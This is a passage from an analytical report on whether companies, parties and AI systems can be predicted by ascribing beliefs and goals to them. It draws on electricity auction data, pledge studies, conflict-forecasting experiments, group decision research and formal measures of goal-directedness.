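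Lack of information about their rivals doesn't explain why the firms earned less than they could have. Hortaçsu and Puller tested a simple rule that used only information available at the time. Each firm would assume that its rivals would bid as they had three days earlier, and choose the best reply. The rule would have earned the firms an average of $1,193 an hour, compared with a maximum of $1,204.

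Hortaçsu and Puller suggest that many small firms were rational not to set up a trading operation, because even a simple one might cost $3 million to establish and $1 million a year to run. The figures make this doubtful for some of them. Guadalupe missed about $2,200 in each evening hour. One such hour each weekday, leaving out days with congestion, adds up to more than $400,000 a year. If two other hours a day had been as profitable, the gains would have covered the running costs. *Does Strategic Ability Affect Efficiency?* (Hortaçsu, Luco and colleagues, 2019), a later study of the same market, reports that people in the industry thought each firm's stakes were probably high enough to pay for a basic operation.

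Firms also learned slowly, with the average score rising by about three percentage points every 100 days. Kasberger and Woodward (2025) cite research by Doraszelski, Lewis and Pakes on a newly deregulated British electricity market, where the standard model of rational bidding could explain what firms did only after three to four years. Kasberger and Woodward say that this model does not apply to auctions held soon after deregulation or a large shock.

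We can predict the Texas firms better if we assume that some of them think less carefully about their rivals than others do. Hortaçsu and colleagues used a "cognitive hierarchy", a model from experiments on how people play games. A level-0 firm doesn't think about its rivals and offers the same quantity whatever the price. A level-1 firm assumes that all its rivals are level-0 and makes its best bid on that assumption. A level-2 firm assumes that its rivals are a mixture of levels 0 and 1, and so on. Larger firms tended to be at higher levels, while the smallest of the 12 firms in the model had about an even chance of being at level 0. The model explained 67 per cent of the variation in profits, compared with 49 per cent for a model in which every firm made the best reply to its rivals' actual bids.

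Dennett's method allows this kind of adjustment. The better model still ascribes beliefs to every firm above level 0, but these beliefs are partly false, because each firm assumes its rivals think less far ahead than it does. Hortaçsu and colleagues describe it as an "as-if" model of management practices.

### Promises that governments keep

A party's manifesto gives forecasters a public list of what the party intends to do, which car makers rarely provide. Royed, Thomson and colleagues (2017) checked more than 20,000 pledges from 57 election campaigns in 12 countries. Many of the parties that entered government were highly likely to keep their pledges, and significantly more likely than parties that stayed out of government. Naurin, Royed and Thomson, in *Party Mandates and Democracy*, report that in most countries, most of the time, parties act on a majority of their pledges. In an earlier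 review of the research, François Pétry and Benoît Collette (2009) put the average share of pledges kept at 67 per cent.

According to *The Fulfillment of Parties' Election Pledges*, parties are most likely to keep their pledges when they don't have to share power in government, even if they lack a majority in the legislature. A party in a coalition is most likely to keep a pledge if it provides the head of government and one of its partners made a similar pledge.

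The comparison with parties outside government is more informative than the overall fulfilment rate, because some pledges come true whoever wins. A party may promise to keep a popular programme that its opponents would also keep, or promise growth just before a boom. Suppose governments fulfil 70 per cent of their pledges and 45 per cent of the opposition's also come true. Someone who always predicted that the government's pledges would come true would be right 70 per cent of the time, but only the 25-point difference would be evidence that it mattered whose pledges they were.

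A forecaster could also predict much of this from the design stance, by reading the manifesto as a plan of work and checking whether anyone can block it. When the plan breaks down, we need to ask what the party believes and wants. If a party promises both lower taxes and a balanced budget, and a recession makes it impossible to deliver both, we can't tell from the manifesto which promise the party will drop. Overall rates of pledge-keeping don't show how well anyone could predict such choices.

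Pledges are better evidence of what a party intends than of what it believes. Moen's party, which officially denies global warming, could promise to block climate policies and keep that promise whether or not its denial was sincere.

### Parties that follow rules of thumb

In the simplest models of elections, parties want as many votes as possible. With two parties and voters spread along a line from left to right, Anthony Downs argued in 1957 that both should move towards the middle. With several parties and more than one issue, there is often no stable set of best positions, because each party's move changes where the others should stand. In 2005, Michael Laver simulated parties that follow simple rules instead. He used four, three of which Good Authority's *a tournament of party strategies* also lists:

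- **Sticker** never changes its position.
- **Aggregator** moves to the average position of its current supporters.
- **Hunter** keeps moving in the same direction if its last move won votes, and otherwise turns around and tries another.
- **Predator** moves towards the largest party.

Hunter was good at winning votes, although it uses only information about whether its last move helped. For *A Tournament of Party Decision Rules*, Fowler and Laver (2008) then invited other researchers to submit rules, and ran them all against one another in long simulations with two policy dimensions. The winning rule "satisficed" in the short run, settling for enough support instead of seeking the most. It was also "parasitic" on the choices of other successful rules, and it used a secret signal to recognise parties that followed the same rule and avoid attacking them. Its lead grew when Fowler and Laver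 made successful rules more common over time.

The tournament result shows that a party can win many votes in the long run without trying to maximise them at each step. It doesn't prove that rules of thumb beat perfect maximising, because no rule in the tournament could calculate the vote-maximising position. The best rule also depends on the aim. Lehrer and Schumacher report in *Governator vs. Hunter and Aggregator* that Aggregator was the best rule for matching parties' positions to voters' views in simulations by Laver and Ernest Sergenti.

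Hunter matters most for the question of belief. A party that follows it looks from outside as if it knows what voters want. Suppose the party happens to move left in the same month that a rival's leader is caught taking bribes, and its support rises. Under Hunter, it will move further left. A party that believed its gains came from the scandal would have no reason to. In ordinary months, a party following Hunter and a party with beliefs about voters might be indistinguishable.

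### Random shoppers and random traders

Gary Becker argued in *Irrational Behavior and Economic Theory* (1962) that markets can look rational even if nobody in them is. Suppose shoppers each divide $100 between petrol and food at random, with every division equally likely. On average they spend $50 on petrol, which buys 25 gallons at $2 a gallon but only 12.5 at $4. They buy less petrol when its price rises, as economic theory predicts, although no shopper takes the price into account. Becker made a similar argument about firms, which can't go on spending more than they earn, whatever their managers think.

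Dhananjay Gode and Shyam Sunder (1993) simulated markets in which buyers and sellers made offers at random. The only restriction was that no buyer could pay more than an item was worth to it and no seller could accept less than its cost. These markets achieved about 99 per cent of the possible gains from trade, roughly as much as markets with human traders. Without the restriction, the random traders did much worse.

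The random traders do well mainly because they are not allowed to trade at a loss. If a seller's cost is $6 and the item is worth $10 to a buyer, they can trade only at a price between the two, so the trade creates a gain of $4 whatever prices they offered. But Dave Cliff showed in 1997 that the random traders' prices come close to the theoretical ones only when the supply and demand curves have certain shapes.

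Used-car prices are an example of a pattern that nobody plans. Busse, Knittel and Zettelmeyer (2009), in *Pain at the Pump*, compared the most and least fuel-efficient quarters of the cars on sale. When petrol rose by $1, the price of the most efficient cars rose relative to the least efficient by $363 for new cars and $2,839 for used ones. In the new-car market, most of the adjustment was in what people bought, with the most efficient quarter's market share rising by 20 per cent and the least efficient quarter's falling by 24 per cent. The price pattern that Tollefsen expects from Ford is therefore much stronger among used cars, whose prices no single company sets. The fact that inefficient cars get cheaper when petrol gets more expensive is not enough, on its own, to show that any company has beliefs.

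Langer and Miller's evidence is harder to dismiss in this way, because it concerns incentives that particular companies chose to offer, and no restriction like Gode and Sunder's forced Toyota to charge more for the Prius.

### Where the environment leaves little choice

In *Rational Choice and Social Theory* (1994), Debra Satz and John Ferejohn generalized this argument, claiming that rational choice theory works best where the environment leaves little choice. A firm in a highly competitive market must keep its costs down or it will close, and a party that never seeks votes will disappear. We can predict what both will do from their situation, without knowing much about anyone's psychology. Shoppers and voters have more freedom, so the theory predicts their behaviour less well.

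If Satz and Ferejohn are right, Tollefsen's method works best in harsh environments, where its success is the weakest evidence of belief because the environment would also explain it.

The Texas auction suggests that a firm's environment only partly explains its behaviour. The auction was a small part of most firms' business, so they could bid badly for months and survive. That helps to explain why so many did, as Satz and Ferejohn would expect. But Reliant bid well under the same auction rules. If those rules had forced it to bid well, Central Power and Light should have bid well too.

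Selection by the environment can also produce rational-looking behaviour, as Armen Alchian pointed out in 1950. Car pricing doesn't look like a case of this, at least over a few years. General Motors adjusted its prices roughly as the theory predicts and Chrysler didn't, and both went bankrupt in 2009.

### A nuclear plant shuts down

A firm that understands its market should respond well to new conditions, while a firm that merely survived selection might not. The Texas electricity market provided a test in October 2002, when an outage at a nuclear plant took about 2,300 megawatts off the grid for two months. With less cheap power available, the remaining firms could expect to lose fewer sales by asking for higher prices. A firm that thought about its rivals should therefore have offered less extra power for each dollar increase in price.

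Hortaçsu and colleagues compared bids before and during the outage. The three largest firms in their model offered about 73 megawatts more for each extra dollar in the price before the outage, and about 26 more during it. About 19 megawatts of this drop remained after allowing for changes in the firms' own costs and for differences between the firms. The three smallest firms adjusted to changes in their own costs but did not respond to the outage in this way.

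Hortaçsu and colleagues also fitted their cognitive hierarchy model to the months outside the outage and used it to predict profits during the outage. It explained 56 per cent of the variation in profits, against 25 per cent for the model of perfect replies. So beliefs ascribed to firms from their ordinary bidding still gave useful predictions when conditions changed.

But the outage doesn't rule out a simpler explanation. The grid operator published the combined bids of all firms after two days. A firm that always replied to its rivals' bids of three days earlier would have adjusted to the outage within a week, even if nobody there had heard of it. The comparison covers two months, so it can't distinguish that firm from one that understood what had happened. The first two days would be more revealing, because only a firm that knew about the outage and saw what it meant could have changed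 its bids in response that soon.

False information would be an even better test. Some Texas firms bought data from a company that measured rival plants' output with sensors near the transmission lines. Suppose a faulty sensor wrongly showed that a large plant had stopped. A firm that trusted the data would bid as if the plant were down and lose money, while one that only reacted to market results would bid as before. A false belief would explain why the firm's mistake followed the false report so closely, whereas selection wouldn't.

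Even then, the belief might belong to the traders and not the firm. Hortaçsu and colleagues used LinkedIn and other public sources to identify who had probably run each firm's trading. Controlling for whether any of these people had a degree in economics, business or finance reduced the estimated effect of firm size by almost four-fifths. Their information about staff was patchy and the sample was only 12 firms, but the result is what Backes would expect. The obvious next step would be to test whether a firm that bid well kept bidding well after its traders left. The Texas data can't be used to test this, because mostly the same people ran the bidding throughout.

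## Experiments on forecasting, group decisions and the ascription of beliefs

Hortaçsu and colleagues compared statistical models of the Texas firms' behaviour. To find out whether people predict organisations better by assuming that they are rational, we need forecasters who apply different methods to the same decisions without knowing the outcomes. Forecasting researchers have run such tests, using real disputes involving unions, companies and governments.

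### Game theorists, students and role-players

Kesten Green (2002), in *Forecasting decisions in conflict situations*, gave forecasters descriptions of six real conflicts and, for each one, a list of three to six decisions to choose from. He compared three methods:

- **Unaided judgement.** People with no special knowledge, mostly students, read the description and picked the decision they thought most likely.
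- **Game theory.** Experts in game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide, did the same. Green wrote to 558 of them and 21 sent forecasts.
- **Role-playing.** Each student took one role, such as union negotiator or finance director, and acted out the dispute with others until they reached a decision or ran out of time. Their decision was the forecast.

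The game theorists were right 37 per cent of the time, the unaided judges 28 per cent and the role-players 64 per cent. Someone picking at random would have been right 27 per cent of the time.

Commentators suggested that game theory might suit other kinds of conflict better. Green (2005), in *Game theory, simulated interaction, and unaided judgement for forecasting decisions in conflicts*, therefore added three conflicts of types that game theorists had tried to forecast in their own research. The table gives the percentage of correct forecasts, with later results for unaided judgement included in all rows but the last:

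| Conflict | Chance | Unaided judgement | Game theorists | Role-players |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dutch artists seeking state support | 17 | 5 | 6 | 29 |
| American football players' pay | 25 | 13 | 29 | 60 |
| Selling appliances through supermarkets | 33 | 15 | 23 | 75 |
| Telephone company takeover | 25 | 29 | 0 | 40 |
| Steel company investment | 33 | 35 | 22 | 59 |
| Employee's complaint about pay | 25 | 35 | 43 | 60 |
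| Iraq and Syria's dispute over river water | 33 | 51 | 75 | 90 |
| Nurses' strike | 33 | 64 | 50 | 82 |
| *Average of these eight* | 28 | 31 | 31 | 62 |
| Drug company's policy (2002 study only) | 20 | 34 | 84 | 76 |

In the eight conflicts where the parties dealt with each other, the game theorists did no better on average than the students. This would have surprised most of the 77 people whom Green and his colleague Scott Armstrong asked about the methods. Their median guess was that game theorists would be right half the time and role-players 40 per cent of the time. The more experienced game theorists were no more accurate than the others.

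Dennett says the intentional stance gives coarse predictions, so scoring only exact answers may seem unfair to it. In the football dispute, 88 per cent of the game theorists expected a strike, but only 29 per cent chose the long strike that took place. Three of the four options were strikes, so a random pick would have predicted a strike 75 per cent of the time. Green also asked five people to rate, from 0 to 10, how useful each option would have been as a forecast. The role-players' forecasts averaged 6.6, the game theorists' 4.3 and random picks 4.1.

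These results count against the experts' judgement more clearly than against the rational-agent assumption. Green found no evidence that the game theorists had built formal models. He asked five economics students to rate the experts' explanations of their first set of forecasts, and they found little sign of game theory in most of them. Forecasts whose explanations showed stronger signs of it were right 48 per cent of the time, against 33 per cent for the rest, but a difference of that size could easily be due to chance.

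### Two companies, two results

The drug company case is the one most like Tollefsen's Ford example. Upjohn's board had to decide what to do about the drug Panalba, and the consumers whose interests were at stake had no part in the decision. The game theorists did best here and were right far more often than the unaided judges.

*Assessing Game Theory* (2002), Armstrong's commentary on Green's first study, notes that the game theorists' average falls to 28 per cent without this case. Green later left it out too, because he wanted to study how parties in conflict respond to each other. That suits his purpose, but the case matters more for this report than most of those he kept, because Ford's customers don't negotiate with Ford either. Green links the experts' success to the economist Herbert Gintis's idea that people behave like self-interested calculators in anonymous markets but quite differently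 in strategic dealings with one another.

One case with 19 expert forecasts is weak evidence. Armstrong also says he made up details to emphasise how extreme the case was, which may have made the decision easier to predict for anyone who expected the company to put profit first.

The steel case was also a decision within one company, but the result was the opposite. British Steel, which Green disguised as "Zenith", was deciding whether to buy zero, one or two new steel plants. It bought two, but 56 per cent of the game theorists expected it to buy none. Green had groups of ten students play the members of the company's policy committee, and 10 of the 17 groups also chose to buy two.

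Upjohn's board members shared a purpose, whereas British Steel's managers were competing for resources and status. This may explain why treating the company as a single agent worked for Upjohn but not for British Steel. If so, Allison's picture of officials bargaining suits British Steel better, and a forecaster needs to know how united an organisation is before treating it as one agent.

### Thinking about a role and acting it out

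The role-players' success doesn't show that the real parties were irrational. A weak chess player can't predict a strong computer's move by looking for the best one, because they won't find it, but they could have two strong players play out the position and watch. Role-playing may work similarly, since each student looks for good moves for one party and responds to what the others do. The parties might then be fairly rational even though nobody could work out the outcome of their bargaining in advance.

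Green and Armstrong (2009), in *Role thinking*, tested whether forecasters could predict decisions in nine conflicts by imagining themselves as the people involved, without acting out the roles. This is close to Dennett's intentional strategy. The forecasters were 27 naval postgraduate students, who counted as experts, and 103 second-year students of organisational behaviour. The naval students were right 31 per cent of the time and the others 33 per cent, barely above the 28 per cent expected by chance. Groups who acted out the conflicts were right 60 per cent of the time. In the published version, Green and Armstrong (2011) conclude that thinking hard about a conflict isn't enough to predict what groups of people will decide.

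This is some of the strongest evidence against Tollefsen's second premise, that some organisations are reliably predictable from the intentional stance. But it applies mainly to bargaining, and the forecasters chose from lists that had already ruled out many possibilities. They didn't have to predict that the nurses would want more money or that Iraq would object to losing its water. Even in Dennett's chess example, the intentional stance only narrows the possible moves to about half a dozen, and these forecasters started with at most six options.

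Role-playing also bears on Backes's objection that our predictions are really about the members. The students played individual people, such as the two union negotiators, two managers and one mediator in the nurses' dispute, so the method works by simulating members. But the students don't have to be much like the people they play. In eight of the steel groups, Green cast "natural leaders" as the chairman and students who were good with numbers in the financial roles. Five of those eight groups predicted correctly, as did five of the nine in which he assigned roles at random. This suggests, though from only a few groups, that a person's position and instructions matter more than their personality.

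By Dennett's standard we should also compare the effort each method takes. Green assumes that an hour of a student's time costs at most a sixth as much as an expert's, and his role-plays used six students on average. A role-play forecast therefore cost about as much as a game theorist's forecast and was more often right.

Green's thesis, *Forecasting Decisions in Conflicts*, adds a method that doesn't require forecasters to ask what the parties believe. Forecasters who made structured comparisons with similar conflicts were right 45 per cent of the time, while game theorists and experts without a formal method were each right about a third of the time. Forecasters who claim that the intentional stance adds predictive power therefore have to show that it predicts better than comparisons with similar conflicts, as well as better than guessing.

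Researchers have recently begun using language models as role-players. In *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026), models play a repeated security dilemma, in which one side's efforts to protect itself can threaten the other. The paper presents the method as a complement to historical analysis and human experiments. *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (2025) tests models as stand-ins for people in business experiments. The models were more reliable in roles that required responding directly to payoffs than in roles that required interpreting other players' signals, which negotiators do constantly. The paper also warns that a model may reproduce a human result for the wrong reason. A commentary on AI wargames in *War on the Rocks* argues that such games provide data about language models, not about the human behaviour behind conflicts. To show that models can replace Green's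 students, researchers would have to score the models' role-plays against real organisations' decisions.

### Teams and individuals in the same game

Committees take many of an organisation's decisions, so it matters whether people decide more rationally together than alone. Bornstein and Yaniv (1998) tested this in *Individual and Group Behavior in the Ultimatum Game*. In this bargaining game, one side proposes how to divide 100 points, each worth money, and the other accepts or rejects. If it rejects, both get nothing. If both sides care only about money and know this about each other, the proposer should demand 99 points and the recipient should accept the remaining one.

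Bornstein and Yaniv ran two experiments, each with 80 male students. Twenty played as individuals, in ten pairs, and sixty played in teams of three, with ten teams proposing and ten responding. Each team discussed its decision face to face. They tripled the stakes for teams so that each member could earn as much as an individual player. In the second experiment, the proposers put paper money in sealed envelopes so that the experimenter who delivered the offers couldn't see them.

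They considered three hypotheses. If teams are more competitive than individuals, they should demand more as proposers and reject more offers as recipients. If teams are more rational, they should demand more but reject offers no more often. If discussion only gives teams a better idea of what people consider fair, they should demand the same on average as individuals but reject fewer offers.

In the first experiment, individuals demanded an average of 51.4 per cent of the total and teams 60.8 per cent. In the second, the figures were 56.4 and 66.6 per cent. Teams and individuals each rejected one of the 20 offers they received. This pattern fits the second hypothesis best, but with so few rejections it is hard to be confident about how teams treat low offers.

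Behaving more rationally isn't the same as being easier to predict. The published demands let us compare two forecasts, one that every proposer will ask for all but the smallest possible amount and one that everyone will split the money equally:

| Forecast | Average error for individuals | Average error for teams |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Demand nearly everything | 45 points | 35 points |
| Split equally | 5 points | 14 points |

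The forecast based on pure self-interest does better for teams than for individuals, but an equal split is still a much better forecast for both. Erev, Roth and colleagues point out that experiments designed to show whether a theory is false are less suited to showing how good an approximation it is. That distinction matters here because the self-interest theory is false for both teams and individuals but is a better approximation for teams.

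The prediction that a rational agent will demand 99 points also assumes that the agent expects the recipient to accept a single point. An agent that wants money but expects people to turn down insulting offers should ask for less. If recipients always accept 40 points but accept a single point only half the time, a demand for 60 earns 60 points and a demand for 99 earns 49.5 on average. Bornstein and Yaniv suggest another reason why teams may have asked for more than individuals. Teams were making offers to other teams, and may have assumed that an offer needed to satisfy only two of the three members. Researchers could test this by having teams make offers to individuals.

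### When teams do worse

In *Are Groups more Rational than Individuals?*, Kugler, Kausel and Kocher (2012) review 25 years of similar experiments. They conclude that in games against others, teams behave more like the rational, selfish players of game theory than individuals do.

More rational and self-interested teams don't always end up better off. In a prisoner's dilemma, for example, each of two players might earn $3 if both cooperate and $1 if both refuse, while a player who refuses when the other cooperates gets $5 and leaves the other with nothing. Refusing pays more whatever the other player does, so game theory predicts that both will refuse and earn $1 each. In nearly all the studies by Chester Insko, John Schopler and their colleagues, teams refused more often than individuals. Possible reasons include greed that team members encourage in one another, fear of what the other team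 will do, and the difficulty of blaming anyone in particular for a team's choice. Conversable Economist's *Are Groups More Rational than Individuals* (2012) draws the same lesson from a survey by Gary Charness and Matthias Sutter.

Kugler and colleagues report mixed results for tasks without an opponent. Discussion reduced overconfidence by 24 per cent in one experiment, and teams did better than individuals in simulated decisions about monetary policy. But teams were more likely than individuals to put more money into a failing project. They were also more easily swayed by a decoy, an inferior third option that makes one of the other two look better. Findings conflict on whether teams take more or fewer risks than individuals.

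Teams have the clearest advantage over individuals when one member can point out the right answer and the others will recognise it. Suppose 40 per cent of people would find the answer alone, and a team finds it whenever at least one member does. A team of three will then succeed 78 per cent of the time (1 − 0.6³). Such a team looks far more rational than an average individual, but it finds the answer because a member does, so its success gives no reason to credit the team with a view of its own. A team that beat this benchmark would be more interesting, because its members would have worked out together something that none would have seen alone. David Cooper and John Kagel reported in 2005 that teams did beat it in their more difficult games.

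Teams also tend to discuss what most members already know and neglect what only one of them knows. This is a problem for Dennett's rule of ascribing to a system the truths available to it, and it suggests that failures like the one on the Sides can happen without the confusion of combat.

Three students who talk for ten minutes are also a poor model of a navy because they have no standing rules, past commitments or colleagues elsewhere who must act on what they decide. The experiments show that joint decisions can make behaviour more rational, but none of the experiments compares a forecast that treats the team as an agent with one based on its members' views.

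### What people mean when they say a company believes something

Some psychologists have studied how people ascribe beliefs to organisations. On the summative view, someone who says that a company wants something is talking indirectly about its members. Jenkins, Dodell-Feder and colleagues (2014), in *The Neural Bases of Directed and Spontaneous Mental State Attributions*, tested whether people use such sentences that way.

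In one experiment, 116 students and staff at Yale received eight short stories. In four of them, a group could have a mental state that none of its members had. For example, some members of a community association want punk at an event and hate classical music, while others want classical and hate punk, so the association settles on classic rock. In the other four, all the members could have a mental state that the group lacked. In one of these, the members of a group that campaigns against the death penalty also form a society to discuss American history. They all want to fight the death penalty, but the history society may not.

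Each participant answered only one type of question (about the group, about each member or about any member), on a scale from 1 ("No") to 7 ("Yes"). In stories like the one about music, people agreed more with statements about the group than with statements about any of its members, and their average answer about the group was clearly on the "yes" side. In stories like the one about the history society, they agreed less with statements about the group.

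The simple summative view therefore looks wrong about how people talk. But different people answered each question, so the study compares averages and doesn't show that any one person would ascribe a state to a group while denying it to every member. The examples also concern wanting, preferring and knowing how to do something (one organisation can build a space shuttle although no member could). Saying that the association "prefers" classic rock may mean only that it chose classic rock, much as Backes's hiring committee chose everyone's second favourite. Someone who thinks groups accept things but don't believe them could agree with the participants.

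According to a summary by Jenkins and colleagues, the psychologists Adam Waytz and Liane Young reported in 2012 that the more people see a mind in a group, the less they see minds in its members. This is hard to explain if "the Navy believes" is just short for "the officers believe", since people who ascribed more to the group should then ascribe more to its members too. The finding doesn't refute Backes, who could say that people lose sight of the officers they are really predicting.

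Jenkins and colleagues also scanned the brains of 19 people as they read sentences about a person, a company or neither. In one set of sentences, George Hailwood was sure that rutabaga production was falling, United Food Corp. was sure of it, or the statistics showed it. The researchers used a separate task about individuals' beliefs to locate, in each participant, three brain regions that respond when people think about other people's minds. All three regions were more active for companies than for statistics, and their activity didn't differ significantly between companies and individuals.

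A study with 19 participants can easily miss a real difference, because it has an 80 per cent chance of detecting one only if the difference is at least about two-thirds of a standard deviation. In two of the three regions, even the difference between companies and statistics was smaller than that. Jenkins and colleagues also acknowledge that participants might have been imagining the company's staff, although the sentences about companies mentioned no individuals.

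Even if people think about companies just as they think about individuals, they could be wrong to do so. Researchers have seen activity in the same brain regions when people consider other non-human agents with human-like features. Jenkins and colleagues also mention that people may lose money by reasoning about the "mind" of a market, which on Pettit's account has no mind.

In a second task, participants predicted what the person or company would do. For example, if bacteria might have contaminated United Food Corp.'s asparagus, would the company recall it or cover up the incident? Brain activity was again similar for companies and individuals. But the region that Jenkins and colleagues link most closely to beliefs was, on average, no more active than at rest in either case. The participants may have been predicting from a general idea of how companies behave, without considering what the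 particular company believed.

No one could check their predictions either, because the companies were fictional. Researchers could use real decisions instead, such as Upjohn's. They could ask some forecasters what the company believed and wanted, ask others what its directors believed and wanted, and give a third group only a list of what other drug companies had done. If the first group predicted best with the same information and effort, that would be direct evidence of the added predictive power that Backes says is missing.

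## The same test applied to artificial agents

When we correctly predict a company's behaviour by treating it as an agent, its directors' beliefs might explain our success. AI systems are a useful comparison because they have no directors whose beliefs could explain it.

Philosophers of group agency already use machines as examples. List and Pettit describe a robot whose only goal is to set fallen objects upright. Pettit counts it as an agent because it can pursue that goal in different circumstances and adapt its behaviour to them. A sunflower turning towards the sun has much less variation to cope with.

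In *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, List (2021) compares corporations with AI systems at length. He says an agent needs states that represent how things are, states that encode its goals, and the ability to act on its surroundings to pursue those goals. Brains, computers and organisations can all meet these conditions, so List suggests thinking of a company as an AI system that runs on people instead of electronics. The University of Oxford's workshop page *Artificial Intelligence and Collective Agency* also describes group agency as a sort of artificial agency, because people create and shape corporations.

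List treats predictive success only as evidence that something meets his three conditions. He also argues that a profit-maximising firm may fit the economists' model of a self-interested rational agent better than any human. But the Texas electricity bids suggest that many real firms fit it rather badly.

He points out that people make up a company, whereas they usually only design an AI system and switch it on. A drone with a remote pilot is like Backes's car, since we predict it by predicting the pilot. But the designers of a chess program may have no idea what it will play next, so their beliefs about the position can't explain its moves. If we can predict such a program from the intentional stance, we aren't doing so by predicting somebody else.

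### Agents and devices

*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) turns Dennett's test into a calculation that compares two hypotheses about a system. The first is that the system is a "device", described by a table of what it tends to do in each situation. The second is that it is an "agent", described by a goal towards which it usually takes the best step. Both hypotheses allow for mistakes. The observer initially treats the two as equally likely, then shifts the odds according to how probable each one made the observed behaviour.

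Orseau and colleagues tried this on a triangle that moves around a grid containing walls and four coloured balloons. The only goals they considered were reaching one of the balloons. A device could react only to what was directly in front of it and to its own last move, which gives 24 situations. With four possible moves in each, there are about 280 trillion possible tables. Their published figures imply these odds:

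| What the triangle did | Better hypothesis | Odds in its favour |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ran in circles for 25 steps | Device | More than 200 million to 1 |
| Turned whenever it met a wall | Device | More than 10 million to 1 |
| Went straight to a balloon | Agent | About 940 to 1 |
| Reached a balloon in 66 steps when 36 would have done | Agent | About 98,000 to 1 |
| Moved at random for 100 steps | Device | About 12 to 1 |

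The clumsy route is better evidence of agency than the direct one, because it was longer and the balloon was harder to reach. Likewise, an organisation that achieves something difficult after many mistakes may be a more convincing agent than one that does something easy perfectly. The rule "turn when there is a wall in front" predicts the wall-follower better than a desire to avoid walls does, which is a reason not to attribute goals too readily. Both hypotheses predicted the random path badly, so the fact that one predicts better than the other doesn't mean much by itself.

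On another path, the triangle headed for one balloon and then switched to a different one. This path favours the device hypothesis by about a trillion to 1 if the agent hypothesis allows only one goal, but it favours the agent hypothesis by about 700 trillion to 1 if that hypothesis allows the goal to change.

Here, a new desire can't be invented freely whenever a prediction fails, because each change of goal makes the agent hypothesis less probable, by a factor of roughly the number of steps so far times the number of available goals. With four goals to choose from, a change after 20 steps makes the hypothesis about 84 times less probable. It can remain plausible if the goal changes occasionally, but not if it changes at every step.

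Orseau and colleagues deliberately leave out the design stance, which is often the strongest alternative to the intentional stance for predicting what an organisation will do. A navy's standing orders may be short and still cover thousands of situations, so a forecaster who used them might predict the navy's behaviour better than one who used a table of its reactions or one who assumed it had a goal.

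Letting "device" mean any machine at all also causes a problem, because some machines contain a planner that works out the best step towards a goal. Describing an agent as a device then adds at most the length of the planner's description, however long we watch. As one remedy, Orseau and colleagues consider counting computing time as well as length, much as Dennett weighs predictive power against effort.

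### Nine choices out of ten

Suppose a delivery robot comes to ten junctions, turns left or right at each, and takes the turn that leads to its charging point nine times. The forecasters in this table assign the following probabilities to that exact sequence of turns:

| Hypothesis | Probability of the ten turns | Odds against a coin flip |
| --- | --- | --- |
| It turns at random | 0.00098 | – |
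| It wants to reach the charger and turns the right way 90% of the time | 0.0387 | 40 to 1 |
| It wants to reach the charger, with an unknown error rate | 0.0091 | 9 to 1 |
| It wants to reach one of four places, with an unknown error rate | 0.0025 | 2.6 to 1 |
| It turns towards the stronger radio signal 90% of the time | 0.0387 | 40 to 1 |

The second row is 0.9 to the ninth power, multiplied by 0.1. The next row treats every error rate as equally likely beforehand, as Orseau and colleagues do in their basic formula. The row after that assumes each of the three other places would explain only five of the ten turns. The evidence for a goal falls from 40 to 1 to less than 3 to 1 if the forecaster hasn't chosen the goal and the error rate in advance. Choosing an organisation's desires after seeing what it did weakens the evidence by roughly the same amount.

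The last row matters most for the proviso about added predictive power. If the charger sends out a radio signal and the correct turn is always towards it, the simple rule "turn towards the signal" predicts the same turns as the goal does. The evidence still favours the agent hypothesis over the coin by 40 to 1, but the hypothesis adds no predictive power beyond the rule.

To distinguish the agent hypothesis from the rule, we would have to block a corridor so that turning towards the signal leads to a dead end, because more junctions of the same kind won't help. If the robot knows the building and wants to reach the charger, it should turn away from the signal 90 per cent of the time, whereas under the rule it would do so only 10 per cent of the time. Each turn away from the signal then favours the agent hypothesis by 9 to 1, and three in a row favour it by 729 to 1.

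MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, use a similar calculation to score how well a goal predicts a system's choices. The score is the average log probability of the choices under the best goal-based forecast, minus the average under random guessing. A mouse that can go left or right, and goes towards the cheese 80 per cent of the time, scores −0.50 − (−0.69) = 0.19. One that always goes towards the cheese scores 0.69. The robot scores 0.37 a turn, or 3.7 over ten turns. Raising *e* to the power 3.7 gives about 40, the same odds as before.

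Dennett's lectern scores zero. It can do only one thing, so even random guessing predicts it perfectly, and assuming it has a goal cannot improve the prediction. Easy goals also produce low scores. When MacDermott and colleagues enlarged the target area in a simulated grid, a perfect player's score fell because more ways of playing would have succeeded anyway. For the same reason, parties deserve little credit for promising what was already going to happen.

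But the score compares the goal only with chance, so the robot gets the same score whether or not the radio rule predicts it equally well. The score also depends on what we choose to measure. MacDermott and colleagues note that any system that always does the same thing in the same situation looks perfectly goal-directed if we let its goal be to perform exactly those actions. They therefore think we would learn little by scoring a language model on the text it produces.

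To calculate the score, researchers also have to know what would have happened if the system had acted differently, which they rarely can for a company. Hortaçsu and Puller could do something similar in Texas only because the auction rules determined what every alternative bid would have earned.

### Whether the score measures anything in the system

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, doubt that goal-directedness is an objective property. A mouse in a simple maze might want a particular piece of cheese, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry, and all three goals predict the same moves. They conclude that a high score on a measure of goal-directedness shows only that a formal model fits the system. Dennett could accept much of this, as long as how well each interpretation predicts the system's behaviour remains a matter of fact.

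Rajcic and Søgaard also tested whether a network's goal could be found by looking inside it. They trained up to 1,000 small neural networks, each on one of two tasks, then used another program to try to identify each network's task from the numbers stored in it. The program did no better than chance. Their explanation is that networks can do the same job with very different numbers, as functionalists would expect. This suggests that even if two car makers share a belief about petrol, we shouldn't expect to find it in the same kind of file or meeting.

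Their other objection applies directly to groups. Suppose two mice are looking for the same cheese and can see each other's moves. If one moves away from the cheese, the other has to decide whether the first is bluffing or just has a poor sense of smell. To predict either mouse, we have to work out what each thinks the other will do, and the calculation grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions. MacDermott and colleagues' method avoids this by assuming that the rest of the world doesn't react strategically. That assumption is reasonable for a mouse alone in a maze, but not for two navies or for Ford and its rivals.

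### Whether language models have beliefs

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, are a recent test case for the dispute between interpretationists and functionalists, because researchers can both talk to them and examine their internal workings.

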